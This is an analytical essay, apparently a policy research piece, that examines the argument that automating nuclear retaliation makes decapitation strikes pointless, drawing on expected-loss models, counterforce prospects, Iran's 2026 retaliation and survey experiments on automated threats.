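For these systems, the distinction between deciding and executing works well if the trigger is simple. If the rule is to launch after instruments detect ten nuclear explosions on home soil, the people who wrote it have made almost the whole decision. But Wu's examples of triggers include "verified decapitation" and a "confirmed strategic attack", and somebody or something has to verify the decapitation or confirm the attack.

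People often get such judgements wrong. *Is It a Nuke?* (Acton, 2020) describes how states mistake conventional weapons for nuclear ones, and the reverse. In 1962 American intelligence saw Soviet cruise missiles in Cuba and judged them all to be conventional, though some had nuclear warheads. In 2017 North Korea described flights by American B-1B bombers as nuclear bombing drills, more than twenty years after those aircraft lost their nuclear role. In an example from Depp and Scharre, an AI program that detects someone fuelling a missile might report "fueling" or "preparing to launch". The second label is a conclusion, and whether it is right depends on the wider situation. If a launch rule mentioned preparations for launch, the engineer who chose that label would have made part of the launch decision.

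Wu could answer that leaders can settle this in advance too, by having the system retaliate only if the probability of a real attack is at least, say, 95 percent. But that probability depends on what else is happening. Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. On a quiet day, when the chance of an attack is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 1 percent chance of being real. In the middle of a war, when the chance of an attack is one in a hundred, the same alarm has about a 99 percent chance of being real. So the system needs information about how likely an attack is before any alarm. Leaders could provide it, much as Soviet officials were supposed to switch on Perimeter in a crisis, but then retaliation depends again on a choice made at the time, and a surprise attack might kill the leaders before they make it. If the machine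 assesses the situation itself, it makes part of the decision. Lowther and McGiffin's system would go further, since it would also choose the response.

Wu argues more convincingly that leaders have less freedom in a crisis than many people imagine. Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, wrote that American nuclear plans push a president towards options prepared long before, and that the apparatus has its own momentum. But Blair also warned that nobody can overrule a president who orders a launch, so the president's state of mind still matters a great deal.

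### Would designers choose cautious triggers?

Many critics of automation fear that faster responses would make war more likely. Wu answers that a system can respond quickly and still respond very rarely. Because nobody can easily stop it once it has started, its designers will want narrow, conservative triggers that exclude minor or ambiguous incidents.

They would have that incentive, but they would have others too. A government that automates retaliation probably does so because it fears it couldn't retaliate otherwise, and a very strict trigger brings that danger back, which is the problem O'Brien raised. Lowther and McGiffin wanted a response within minutes, which probably means acting on warning of an attack, before any explosion has confirmed it. North Korea's 2022 law sets a loose trigger, though people would probably carry it out. Horowitz and Scharre add that governments may cut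 testing short if they fear that rivals will deploy first, and a cautious rule is not much use if the software that applies it is unreliable.

Wu's prediction is most believable for a state that has many submarines and can therefore wait for overwhelming evidence, but such a state has little need to automate.

High thresholds also leave more room for hostile acts that fall short of them. Wu expects more economic pressure, cyber interference and legal disputes, and regards this as a good sign because rivals would be competing in ways they can still reverse. Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, is much warier of this kind of reasoning. The paradox, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder set out in 1961, is that states confident of avoiding all-out nuclear war may be more willing to start smaller conflicts. Johnson argues that nobody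 can be sure those conflicts will stay small.

### Would brinkmanship lose its use?

Wu also expects brinkmanship to lose its value, because intimidation works on a leader who can still give in, and nobody can change an automated response. This is true once the trigger conditions have been met, but until then leaders still choose whether to blockade a port or shoot down an aircraft, and each step could bring both sides closer to a launch that neither can stop. Schelling's kind of brinkmanship relies on uncontrolled risk, and a launch system that depends on fallible sensors would add to that risk.

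Johnson borrows Robert Jervis's observation that better brakes would not make the game of chicken safer, because the drivers would go faster to seem equally frightening. To show how AI might contribute to escalation, Johnson imagines a war over Taiwan in 2030. A Taiwanese patrol boat sinks a Chinese drone vessel at 6:30 one morning. American and Chinese AI advisers then interpret each other's precautions as preparations for an attack, and by 7:55 the American system is recommending a limited nuclear strike. The scenario cannot show how likely such a war is, and it does not directly test Wu's argument, because its machines only advise the human leaders who give the orders.

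### What AI adds to older arrangements

Wu accepts that delegation is older than AI, and says that AI only formalises and stabilises a separation between deciding and executing that already existed in the Cold War. Wu's argument may therefore not need AI, since delegation to Eisenhower's commanders and through Britain's letters of last resort did not depend on it. If the letters leave an attacker expecting a chance of retaliation well above 9 percent, then by Wu's standard decapitation may have been irrelevant against Britain for decades.

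A machine could still be more dependable than an officer in some circumstances. It would not refuse out of pity, and it could operate in a bunker after the crew had died. A ruler who distrusts his generals, as Kim Jong Un seems to, might therefore prefer it. But an officer can reinterpret an order that no longer makes sense. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of telling forces to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". In 2021 they thought no AI system could understand such broad guidance. Today's language models can interpret instructions like this, but a government would find their behavior harder to predict than that of a fixed rule.

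This complicates Wu's argument. A machine that follows a fixed rule does little more than 1980s electronics or an officer with sealed orders could. Machine learning could help it interpret confusing evidence, but the machine would then take over some of the judgement that Wu says leaders exercised beforehand.

### How much support the argument has

Wu writes that recent work increasingly stresses the stabilising effects of pre-commitment and reduced discretion, but most of the works Wu cites do not support this claim. Wu cites Acton, Johnson and a 2023 book by Scharre, and in the conclusion adds Horowitz and Scharre's report and Depp and Scharre's article.

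Acton's report is about mistaking one kind of weapon for another before launch, and he recommends restraint in buying such weapons, openness about them and better planning. Johnson concludes that AI-enabled weapons make unintended nuclear use more likely, though he accepts that AI could improve early warning and so make a successful first strike harder. Depp and Scharre call dead hands dangerous and destabilising, and want people to exercise real judgement at every critical stage.

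Horowitz and Scharre come closest to Wu. They say that automated retaliation has "a strategic logic under some circumstances", because a government that trusted it would be under less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning. They also acknowledge that banning it might make first strikes more tempting. But they raise this as a drawback of a ban they put forward for discussion, and elsewhere in the report they warn that autonomous systems could limit leaders' choices in a crisis.

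These citations make Wu's reasoning look more widely shared than it is, though they do not make it wrong. It comes from one author's working paper for a company called EPINOVA, and most of the surrounding literature leans the other way. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) reports that several hundred works published since 2022 were mainly negative about using AI in nuclear operations. That finding comes from an internet search with a chatbot and leaves out the views of the American military, so it is only a rough guide.

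Much of the debate has moved on from dead hands. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes a growing body of research on the risks of bringing AI, especially large language models, into nuclear affairs. The Arms Control Association expects AI to enter NC3 over the next decade and to play a larger part in advising decision-makers, and reports that many experts see possible benefits as well as dangers. For *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), War on the Rocks asked Depp and Scharre to revisit their article. They said the Pentagon was giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though some projects continued, such as using AI to protect NC3 against cyberattacks.

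## Whether striking first can still pay

Wu concludes that once retaliation no longer depends on leaders, an attacker cannot reduce its own losses by striking first. A small model can test this. It leaves out any gain from attacking because Wu's argument concerns only losses.

The expected damage from striking first is *r* × *D*₁, where *r* is the probability of retaliation and *D*₁ is the damage retaliation would do. The expected damage from waiting is *q* × *D*₂, where *q* is the probability that the other side strikes first and *D*₂ is the damage that strike would do. *D*₁ is usually smaller than *D*₂, because a first strike destroys some of the weapons that could have hit the attacker. If *q* is 0.3 and *D*₂ is 100, which are also invented numbers, the expected damage from waiting is 30.

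| Situation | *r* | *D*₁ | Cost of striking first | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation depends on the leader | 0.4 | 60 | 24 | 30 |
| The defender has committed itself in advance | 0.95 | 60 | 57 | 30 |
| The same, but the attacker destroys more of the weapons | 0.95 | 20 | 19 | 30 |

If retaliation depends on a leader whom the attacker can kill, the attacker expects to lose less by striking first than by waiting. Pre-commitment raises the expected loss from striking to 57, so waiting is better, as Wu predicts. But if counterforce then cuts retaliatory damage from 60 to 20, striking first is better again, even though retaliation is still 95 percent likely. Making retaliation certain wouldn't help much, because striking would still be better whenever retaliatory damage (*D*₁) was below 30. Wu is therefore wrong to call decapitation a necessary condition for a first strike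 to reduce losses.

Pre-commitment still helps the defender a lot. With *D*₁ at 60, it raises Ellsberg's critical risk, the chance of being attacked at which striking first becomes the better choice, from 24 percent to 57 percent. Counterforce lowers the critical risk to 19 percent.

### How sure the attacker has to be

Wu's answer to counterforce, that no attacker could verify its success, sets the bar too high. An attacker comparing costs needs good odds rather than proof. Let *c* be its confidence that a strike will cut *D*₁ to 20, and assume that *D*₁ otherwise stays at 60. Striking first then costs

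0.95 × [20*c* + 60(1 − *c*)],

which is less than 30 once *c* passes about 71 percent. If a failed strike brought damage of 100 instead of 60, the attacker would need about 86 percent.

But even 71 percent may be out of reach. The attacker has to destroy silos, mobile launchers, submarines and bombers, all before the defender can launch on warning. If each of these five tasks had an independent 90 percent chance of success, all five would succeed only 59 percent of the time. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real targets. His co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, wondered whether a president would believe that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post,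 similarly argues that a large technological lead might make a disarming strike possible, but not certain enough to justify trying it.

Destroying half of an arsenal also does not halve the damage. Suppose a defender has 1,000 warheads, each of which would destroy 1 percent of whatever was still standing when it arrived. If 500 got through, the damage would be 99 out of 100. Striking first is worthwhile in the model only if the damage is below 31.6 when *r* is 0.95. To achieve that, the attacker would have to stop all but 37 warheads, or over 96 percent of them. A single missile submarine can carry as many as 200, according to Winter-Levy, so missing one could be enough to push the damage above that limit.

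Wu's focus on leaders makes good sense for the largest arsenals. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026), a paper on weapons that travel part of the way round the Earth in orbit, argues that an attack that would destroy a large fraction of American nuclear forces is extremely hard to imagine. It warns in particular about an attack that would kill the president and the other people who could order a reply. Smaller arsenals give an attacker fewer weapons to find. China is building hundreds of new missile silos, but an enemy knows where to aim at them because they do not move. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* reports that Chinese writings still express concern about whether enough of the force would survive a first strike.

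### Calm and crisis

Everything so far has assumed a 30 percent chance of being attacked, as in a severe crisis. In a quiet year that chance, *q*, might be 1 percent. The expected loss from waiting would then be 1, compared with 19 from striking first, so a strike would make no sense.

An attacker that felt safe would need some prize to make a strike worthwhile. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper mainly about the race to build advanced AI, includes a formula for this case. If a strike disarms the enemy with probability *π*, and failure brings damage *D*, then, leaving aside a fixed cost of acting, the prize has to be worth at least

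(1 − *π*)*D* / *π*.

If *D* is 100, the prize must be worth at least 100 to justify a strike with a 50 percent chance of working, about 11 if the chance is 90 percent, and about 1 if it is 99 percent. Leaders affect this calculation only to the extent that killing them raises *π*, the chance that the strike works.

At the other extreme, if *q* is 60 percent, waiting brings a loss of 60, while striking first against the pre-committed defender in the table brings a loss of 57. Striking first is then slightly better, even without any improvement in counterforce. Wu thinks the argument is strongest when an attack seems imminent, but that is also when *q* is highest and the fear that pre-commitment must overcome is greatest.

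The defender's forces are also harder to destroy in a crisis. In peacetime, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and many of their submarines in port. When they expect an attack, they move the launchers out and send more submarines to sea. An attacker has the most reason to strike during a crisis, but the weapons are then hardest to hit, unless better sensors can find them after they have moved.

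### Finding missiles on trucks

A mobile launcher is a large truck that carries a missile and hides under bridges, in tunnels or beneath netting. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and countries parade their launchers in public, which provides pictures for training an image-recognition program. AI could therefore shrink the area that an attacker has to search and bombard. A report from workshops that the RAND Corporation held on the subject in 2017 warned that even a modest improvement in combining data about enemy missiles might "substantially undermine a state's sense of security" (quoted in Government Executive, 2018).

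Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that an attacker who finds a truck-mounted launcher must also pass its location to a weapon and get the weapon there before the launcher moves. A launcher driving at 50 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 25 kilometres after half an hour, an area of nearly 2,000 square kilometres if it can drive in any direction. After ten minutes the area is only about 220 square kilometres, so faster missiles and continuous tracking would help an attacker a great deal. But doubling the launcher's speed quadruples the area, and the defender doesn't need good AI to do this.

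Other countermeasures are just as simple. Lalwani mentioned covering roads with netting and building dummy launchers. In a war, a state might also shoot down satellites to open gaps in coverage, although this would be provocative.

### Finding submarines

Submarines are even harder to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies search mostly by sound, and modern missile submarines are quieter than much of the sea around them. Winter-Levy said these submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with one another.

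In the optimistic case for the attacker, AI could combine faint clues from sonar, detectors that pick up the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull, and satellites that look for wakes. Underwater drones might follow a submarine once it was found. Horowitz adds that sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could give warning when a submarine passed through. Ocean-based forces have been vulnerable before. The United States tracked Soviet submarines quite well for part of the Cold War, partly because they were noisy and had to use such passages.

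Most specialists who have studied the problem doubt that AI will bring those days back soon. Sanchez examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and new acoustic methods in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* and found that only AI processing of passive sonar (listening without sending out a signal) really improves detection, and only gradually. Sanchez sees no meaningful near-term threat to submarines that are hard to find today. Stefanick notes in *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025) that the undersea technologies that threaten missile submarines can also protect them. Winter-Levy reported that Stefanick expects these submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Drones have little power and communicate poorly underwater, and an attacker would need enormous numbers of them to watch even part of an ocean.

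### What a large lead in AI might buy

These judgements assume that the attacker improves its tools step by step while the defender responds. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large lead in AI could let the attacker improve them too quickly and cheaply for the defender to keep up. Pimpale attributes the failure of counterforce so far to cost rather than physics. If the defender's missile costs $1 million and the attacker's interceptor costs $10 million, the defender can add missiles for less than the attacker spends to stop them. If AI automates the engineering and the interceptor costs $100,000, the defender's next missile becomes a waste of money.

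Pimpale expects a successful first strike to become possible by the mid-2030s. The attacker would build dense networks of radar and laser satellites to find submarines and mobile launchers, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of orbital interceptors to stop any surviving missiles. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads and might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would make a strike easier for a government to contemplate.

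Pimpale's longer version, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, assumes that the war takes place between 2032 and 2038, that either the United States or China is well ahead of the other in AI, and that the attacker needs two to five years to turn that lead into weapons. The most feasible strike comes without warning in peacetime, and the plan depends on missile defence, perhaps including 100,000 interceptors in space. The United States now has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55 percent chance of a hit. Firing four at each incoming missile would cover only eleven missiles, with about a 37 percent chance that at least one got through, assuming each shot was independent.

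Pimpale's schedule may be too slow for software. Pimpale expected AI to complete multi-day software tasks independently in the early 2030s, but by late 2026 models were often finishing tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This evidence does not apply to factories, rocket launches or tests at sea. Pimpale accepts that research would eventually be limited by how fast people could carry out experiments.

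Secrecy is also a problem, because a defender would notice tens of thousands of interceptors going into orbit unless the attacker could disguise them. The defender could then respond with tunnels and decoys, which Pimpale says it could build relatively quickly. Because the strike comes in peacetime, *q* is low and the plan has to work almost perfectly. The scenario is a good reason not to assume that counterforce will stay hopeless, but it is weaker as a forecast, since several huge projects would have to succeed together before a rival reacts.

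### Breaking the command system by computer

An attacker could also try to stop the launch order from reaching the missiles. In the model, this lowers *r* instead of *D*₁. Winter-Levy considered cyber attack the most plausible way for AI to threaten NC3, though also the hardest to assess. American NC3 has more than 150 separate systems, some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and governments will use AI to protect their networks too. Malware might delay a response long enough for the attacker to hunt for launchers, but the attacker could test it only on a copy of the network built from incomplete knowledge. A defender that discovered the malware first might conclude that an attack was coming.

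Wu relies on spare parts and duplicate routes to keep automated retaliation working. These backups offer more protection when they do not share the same weaknesses. If an attacker has an independent 30 percent chance of disabling each of five launch links, the chance of disabling all five is about 0.2 percent. If all five run the same software with the same flaw, that chance could be 30 percent. An attacker cannot hack Britain's handwritten letters of last resort, but could target software on the submarines that carry them.

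### AI for hiding

Defenders can use AI for deception as well. The Modern War Institute, at the US military academy at West Point, describes underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine, false images inserted into satellite feeds, and misleading data fed to detection software. Singer and Graham (2025) report in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* that Chinese forces already train to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an enemy's AI misidentifies them. In the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette (2026) likewise recommends that the American military use AI for deception, large numbers of weapons and resilience against cyber attack.

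The defender has an advantage here because it only has to create doubt. In the model, a few convincing decoys might reduce an attacker's confidence from 75 percent to 65 percent, enough to make waiting the better choice.

However, a defender may not know how well its own deception is working. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that as preventive strikes seem more feasible, nuclear states will move towards hair-trigger alert and take ambiguous warnings more seriously. The rival then sees a higher *q* and has more reason to strike first, even if nobody's submarines have become easier to find. States that doubt their second strike are also the most likely to automate retaliation, and Wu's argument is weakest for them because an enemy might actually destroy their weapons.

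### Iran after Khamenei

Few modern states have lost as many leaders as quickly as Iran did on 28 February 2026. The United States and Israel began an air campaign against the country that day by killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who had the final say on all matters of state. The strikes also killed the defence minister, the army's chief of staff and the head of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the elite force that controls much of Iran's firepower.

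Iran retaliated despite the deaths of its leaders. RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses* reported unprecedented barrages of missiles and drones against Israel, American military and diplomatic sites, and energy facilities in the Persian Gulf. The National's *Iran's 'mosaic defence'* (2026) reported on 5 March that the attacks had continued for days and that their scale surprised many people. *Managing chaos* (Giustozzi, 2026) also found that retaliatory strikes continued after the leaders' deaths.

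It is less clear whether the units were following orders given in advance. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Al Jazeera on 1 March that military units were isolated and acting on "general instructions" they had received earlier. This fits what outsiders knew about the Revolutionary Guards, which had reorganised years before into 31 commands that could each fight alone. But Araghchi also had reason to tell the attackers that killing more leaders would be useless. Farzin Nadimi, a defence specialist quoted by RFE/RL, said the system was designed to help provincial forces resist an invasion, which is a different task from firing missiles across the Gulf. Sascha Bruchmann, of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, inferred from the continuing fire that Iran's command system was still working, so surviving officers may have given new orders. Advance instructions probably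 played some part, but the public evidence is not enough to distinguish their effect from that of decisions other commanders made after Khamenei's death.

Either way, killing the leader did not prevent retaliation. This supports Wu's view that decapitation can fail, though the instructions went to people, not machines. The expectation of retaliation did not prevent the attack either. The attackers could also try to limit the damage from retaliation. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that by mid-April the United States had struck more than 13,000 targets, using AI to combine intelligence and set priorities. Bruchmann expected Iranian retaliation to last as long as Iran had missiles and launchers, so the retaliation depended on *D*₁ as well as *r*.

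Iran had no nuclear weapons, which severely limits the comparison. Its attackers could withstand days of conventional missile strikes, as no country could withstand days of nuclear ones, and they may have gone ahead for that reason. An Iranian commander who fired a drone on old instructions was also taking a much smaller step than an officer starting a nuclear exchange would be. A conventional force that responds slowly on the first day can try again on the second, but a nuclear force may have lost most of its weapons by then.

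Leaders did not stop mattering for long, either. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him. Silverman (2026) reported in *Khamenei orders Iran military response "without geographical limitations"* that in late October the new leader told commanders to update their lists of American and Israeli targets and to respond immediately to "any kind and level of threat".

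## Whether automated threats are more credible

Wu's argument depends on the attacker believing that retaliation will follow automatically. There is little historical evidence on whether an attacker would believe this, because states have hardly ever used an automated launch system to threaten a rival in a crisis. The best evidence comes from three survey experiments that the political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz ran in Britain for *Delegating Destruction*. They expected people to take an automated threat more seriously, because a computer does not take into account that launching would be suicidal unless someone has programmed it to.

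### The Estonia experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz asked people to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030, with Vladimir Putin still in power. Putin announces that if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there, Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, Russian AI would launch by itself as soon as early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft.

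Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line, which measured credibility. They also said whether they would support crossing it, which measured how well the threat worked.

The first study, in September 2023, included 800 British adults, about half of whom read each version. Those who read the automated version put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than the others did. Twenty percent of the automated group strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 percent of the others. Even so, overall support for crossing it was between 42 and 47 percent. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this to Britain's treaty commitment to defend Estonia and to some respondents' suspicion that Putin was bluffing.

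In the first study, the automated version stressed that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz cut this sentence and its counterpart in the other version for their second study, in February 2024, because a real system might well have an override. The new sample of about 1,060 respondents still found the automated threat more credible. They were also slightly less willing to cross the line under the automated threat, but that difference was not statistically significant.

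In the third study, in October 2024, 117 members of Parliament each read both versions in random order. This time automation did not change the threat's credibility, and the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent in both cases. But their support for crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower when the threat was automated, a net change of about ten MPs in this small group.

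### Why the MPs backed down

Oddly, MPs gave way more often to the automated threat, though they found it no more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure how credible the machine's threat was, because the machine was unfamiliar and nobody could bargain with it, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. They compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a person who cannot rule out hell believes in God to be safe. Alternatively, MPs may have thought voters would more readily forgive them for backing down from an unprecedented threat.

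The first explanation works only if people dislike not knowing the odds. Suppose one MP is certain that the chance of nuclear use is 39 percent, and another thinks it equally likely to be 9 percent or 69 percent. The second MP's average is also 39 percent, so if both weigh average outcomes, they face the same choice. Many people do dislike not knowing the odds, as Ellsberg argued in 1961. The second explanation doesn't need this assumption, but it makes automation a convenient excuse for backing down rather than a source of credibility.

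Neither explanation includes the risk of staying out of the war. Schwartz and Horowitz also asked how likely Russia was to launch by mistake even if NATO did not cross the line. In the first study, automation raised this estimate by more than 13 points, slightly more than it raised the estimate for crossing the line. Backing down reduces the danger only by the difference between the two estimates, which automation left roughly unchanged.

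The MPs' answers show the same pattern. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of the study, give the averages:

| Who would decide | Risk if NATO crosses the line | Risk of a mistaken launch if it does not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin | 38.5% | 26.3% | 12.2 points |
| A computer | 39.1% | 28.2% | 10.9 points |

Neither risk changed by a statistically significant amount, so the fall in the difference may be due to chance. But the table contains no evidence that the MPs had more to gain by backing down from the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that fear of an accident could push a target to give in. Their argument makes sense if giving in gets the system switched off, but Putin had not promised that.

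### How much of the effect came from the machine?

All respondents first read a vague threat, in which Putin warned NATO not to attack but did not mention using nuclear weapons. In the first study, 35 percent thought nuclear use more likely than not after the vague threat, and 56 percent did after an explicit one. MPs' average estimate of the likelihood of nuclear use was 34.3 percent after the vague threat, 38.5 percent after an explicit one, and 39.1 percent after an explicit threat that was also automated. For the MPs, nearly all the extra credibility came from making the threat explicit rather than from automating it. Some of the rise may reflect the order of the threats, since everyone read the vague one first.

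Explicit threats made the public see Russia as more dangerous and increased support for military spending and for keeping Britain's nuclear weapons. Automating the threats did not significantly add to these effects, perhaps because opinion was already close to its limit. A leader who had decided to make an explicit threat might therefore see little further political disadvantage in automating it.

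Survey respondents risk nothing in a hypothetical crisis and lose nothing if they abandon Estonia. A real prime minister would have intelligence briefings, allies to consult and perhaps a private message from Moscow. Most MPs are not nuclear experts and would not make the decision. All three studies also used the same adversary, which has a history of nuclear threats.

None of them tested retaliation after a nuclear attack, the case that matters most to Wu. If survivors are likely to want revenge, an ordinary threat to retaliate is already quite believable, so automation adds less. Automation could add more for a state whose leaders and communications might not survive, but Schwartz and Horowitz leave that to future research.

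### Proving that the machine is on

In both versions of the story, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order. In the automated version, they also confirm that the system is on. Schwartz and Horowitz wanted to compare strong forms of both threats, and they accept that doubt about the machine could weaken the automated threat.

In a real crisis, NATO would have plenty of doubts about an automated threat. It would have to believe that the system exists, that it is active and that nobody can override it. If NATO gave each of these an independent 70 percent chance, the chance of all three would be 0.7³, or about 34 percent. In the first study, full belief added 12.3 points to the perceived chance of nuclear use, so 34 percent belief might add about 4. Schwartz and Horowitz are right that a claim can have some effect without convincing anyone completely.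 Four points might sway a government that was almost undecided, but that is a small benefit for letting a computer start a nuclear war.

They suggest that a state could make the claim more believable by demonstrating the system, announcing it publicly or telling rival governments in private. A demonstration could show that a computer is able to launch a missile, but it would hardly prove that no officer was sitting at a hidden console, ready to stop it. Engineers could also install such a console the next day. A leader who had automated nothing could make the same announcements. Former Soviet officials still contradicted one another about how automatic the Perimeter system was after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

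Horowitz and colleagues identified this problem in 2019. They wrote that because automation resides in software, its effects are difficult to demonstrate before a crisis or war. They compared a state that automates its response but cannot prove it to a driver who tears out the steering wheel and then can't throw it out of the window. The driver can no longer swerve, but the other driver doesn't know this and so sees no reason to swerve either.

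| | The adversary believes the claim | The adversary does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| The system is real | The threat may work, but a malfunction could start a war | The adversary crosses the line and the system launches |
| The claim is a bluff | The threat may work, with no machine to malfunction | The leader has to decide whether to launch, as before |

A leader who claims to have automated a threat gains most from a successful bluff. The adversary knows this and so has good reason to doubt the claim. Letting foreign experts inspect the software might convince them that it was real, but the inspection could also teach them how to disable it, and they would have to keep checking that nobody had changed it.

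Safety measures make it even harder to prove that an automated threat will be carried out. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses Perimeter as an example of how a credible commitment can become dangerous, and calls for careful fail-safes and oversight whenever AI commitments are inflexible. This is sensible, but an override weakens the threat if the adversary knows about it. Even an adversary that doesn't know of an override may suspect that any responsible government would have built one.

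Promises of restraint face a similar problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might prove that it would not strike first with weapons developed with AI. One idea is a system that would automatically destroy or lock important American assets if it detected such a strike. The paper treats this idea as speculative, and says it would probably need significant technical work and is far outside what national security officials would now consider. Schelling's house buyer could make a binding bet because a court would enforce it, but no comparable authority can stop a nuclear-armed government from changing its own software.

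### The decision to switch it on

Someone also has to activate the system. Schwartz and Horowitz say whether an adversary believes the system is active will depend on the stakes, the country's technology and the leader's apparent appetite for risk. The stakes and the appetite for risk also affect whether anyone believes an ordinary nuclear threat, so automation may only have moved the credibility problem to the earlier decision to activate the system.

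Automating a threat moves the credibility problem to a decision that is easier to believe. Suppose Russia gains 10 if it keeps Estonia, loses 20 if NATO drives it out and loses 100 in a nuclear war. If Putin waits until NATO has intervened to decide whether to launch, he has to choose between losing 100 by launching and losing 20 by accepting defeat. He would accept defeat, and NATO intervenes because it expects this.

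Now suppose Putin has already switched on a machine that nobody can stop. Nuclear war could follow if NATO intervenes anyway or the machine malfunctions. By the brinkmanship formula, with *W* at 10, *C* at 20 and *D* at 100, switching it on is better for him than leaving it off as long as the chance of war is below 30/110, or about 27 percent. NATO then only has to believe that Putin would risk nuclear war, rather than choose it. But the limit still depends on how bad losing Estonia would be for him. If *C* were 5 instead of 20, the limit would fall to about 14 percent, and NATO would have more reason to suspect that the machine is off.

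The calculation also assumes that he cannot switch the machine off again. If he can, he has a strong reason to do so once NATO aircraft take off, and NATO must again predict his choice. Automation would still matter, because the launch would go ahead if he hesitated, whereas an ordinary threat is carried out only if he orders it. If NATO thought there was a one-in-five chance that he would be asleep, cut off or too slow to stop the machine, the threat would carry a 20 percent risk of launch even if he did not want one.

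*Dead Hand of Revenge* (Zhang 2026), a Stanford research project, examines how leaders who fear a decapitation strike choose between automation and pre-delegation. Zhang argues that the choice depends on a trade-off between revenge and deterrence, on domestic politics and on national attitudes to risk. If so, an adversary judging whether a system is real would have to study the leader and the country as well as the technology. On this point, the leader-centric view remains sound even if the machine later works exactly as designed.

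### Automating the signal instead of the launch

A state could use automation to show its resolve without giving a machine control of its weapons. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) accepts the survey experiments as evidence that people see automation as a commitment. It proposes that a state choose a rule before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute. The rule links each level of resolve to a visible, costly action, such as using up ammunition and equipment. A law or an algorithm then applies the rule, while the leader stays free to fight or back down.

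Such a rule could save a lot of money. Without one, a resolved state has to spend enough to deter an unresolved state from copying it. If copying would be worth $3 billion to the unresolved state, the resolved one must spend at least that much. Under a fixed rule, an unresolved state cannot copy the signal, so even a small expense is enough. In the model, the cheapest rule for a state that is probably resolved is to spend money only in the unlikely case that it won't fight.

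Sawada and colleagues also show how tying hands can make war more likely when some challengers cannot be deterred. In an invented example, one challenger in three will attack whatever happens, and half of defenders would fight back. If the defenders' signals reveal which ones would fight, war occurs in one case in six, because the other defenders give way. If every defender binds itself to fight, war occurs in one case in three. Defenders that would have given way no longer lose to challengers who can be deterred, but they have to fight the rest.

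In the model, the challenger can see the rule and is certain that the state will follow it. If the rule is an algorithm, the challenger must again trust another government's software. The algorithm would also need to measure resolve, and Stein doubted that leaders themselves could always do that.

### Shielding an invasion

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) contrast Perimeter, whose purpose is defensive, with a scenario in which Russia uses an automated threat to protect an invasion of Estonia or Poland.

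Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann argue that nuclear threats made for offensive purposes usually fail because nobody believes them. Sceptics often cite the 1999 Kargil War, in which Pakistan moved troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the new situation, but India fought to push them out. Schwartz and Horowitz think that automation could make such threats more credible. Their results are too mixed to show that this would work, but a leader might try it if it looked promising.

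This possibility counts against Wu's claim that fixed responses make brinkmanship useless. In the Estonia scenario, only Russia has fixed its response. NATO's leaders still have to decide how to respond, so Russia can intimidate them, while they cannot put pressure on the machine. Automation on one side therefore makes brinkmanship more useful to that side.

Wu also says that stability depends on transparent thresholds that both sides recognise. Russia's threshold in the scenario is public, but NATO would not accept it as legitimate, because it protects a conquest. The threshold is also very low. An aggressor would not choose the cautious triggers Wu expects, because it wants the trigger to be the very act it hopes to prevent, which here is the first NATO missile or strike aircraft.

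Wu could fairly reply that the argument concerns retaliation for a first strike. A system that responded only to nuclear explosions on Russian soil could not protect troops in Estonia. But the same sensors, software and missiles might serve both purposes. Turning a defensive system into an offensive one might take little more than a change of settings, and outsiders would struggle to tell which trigger was in use.

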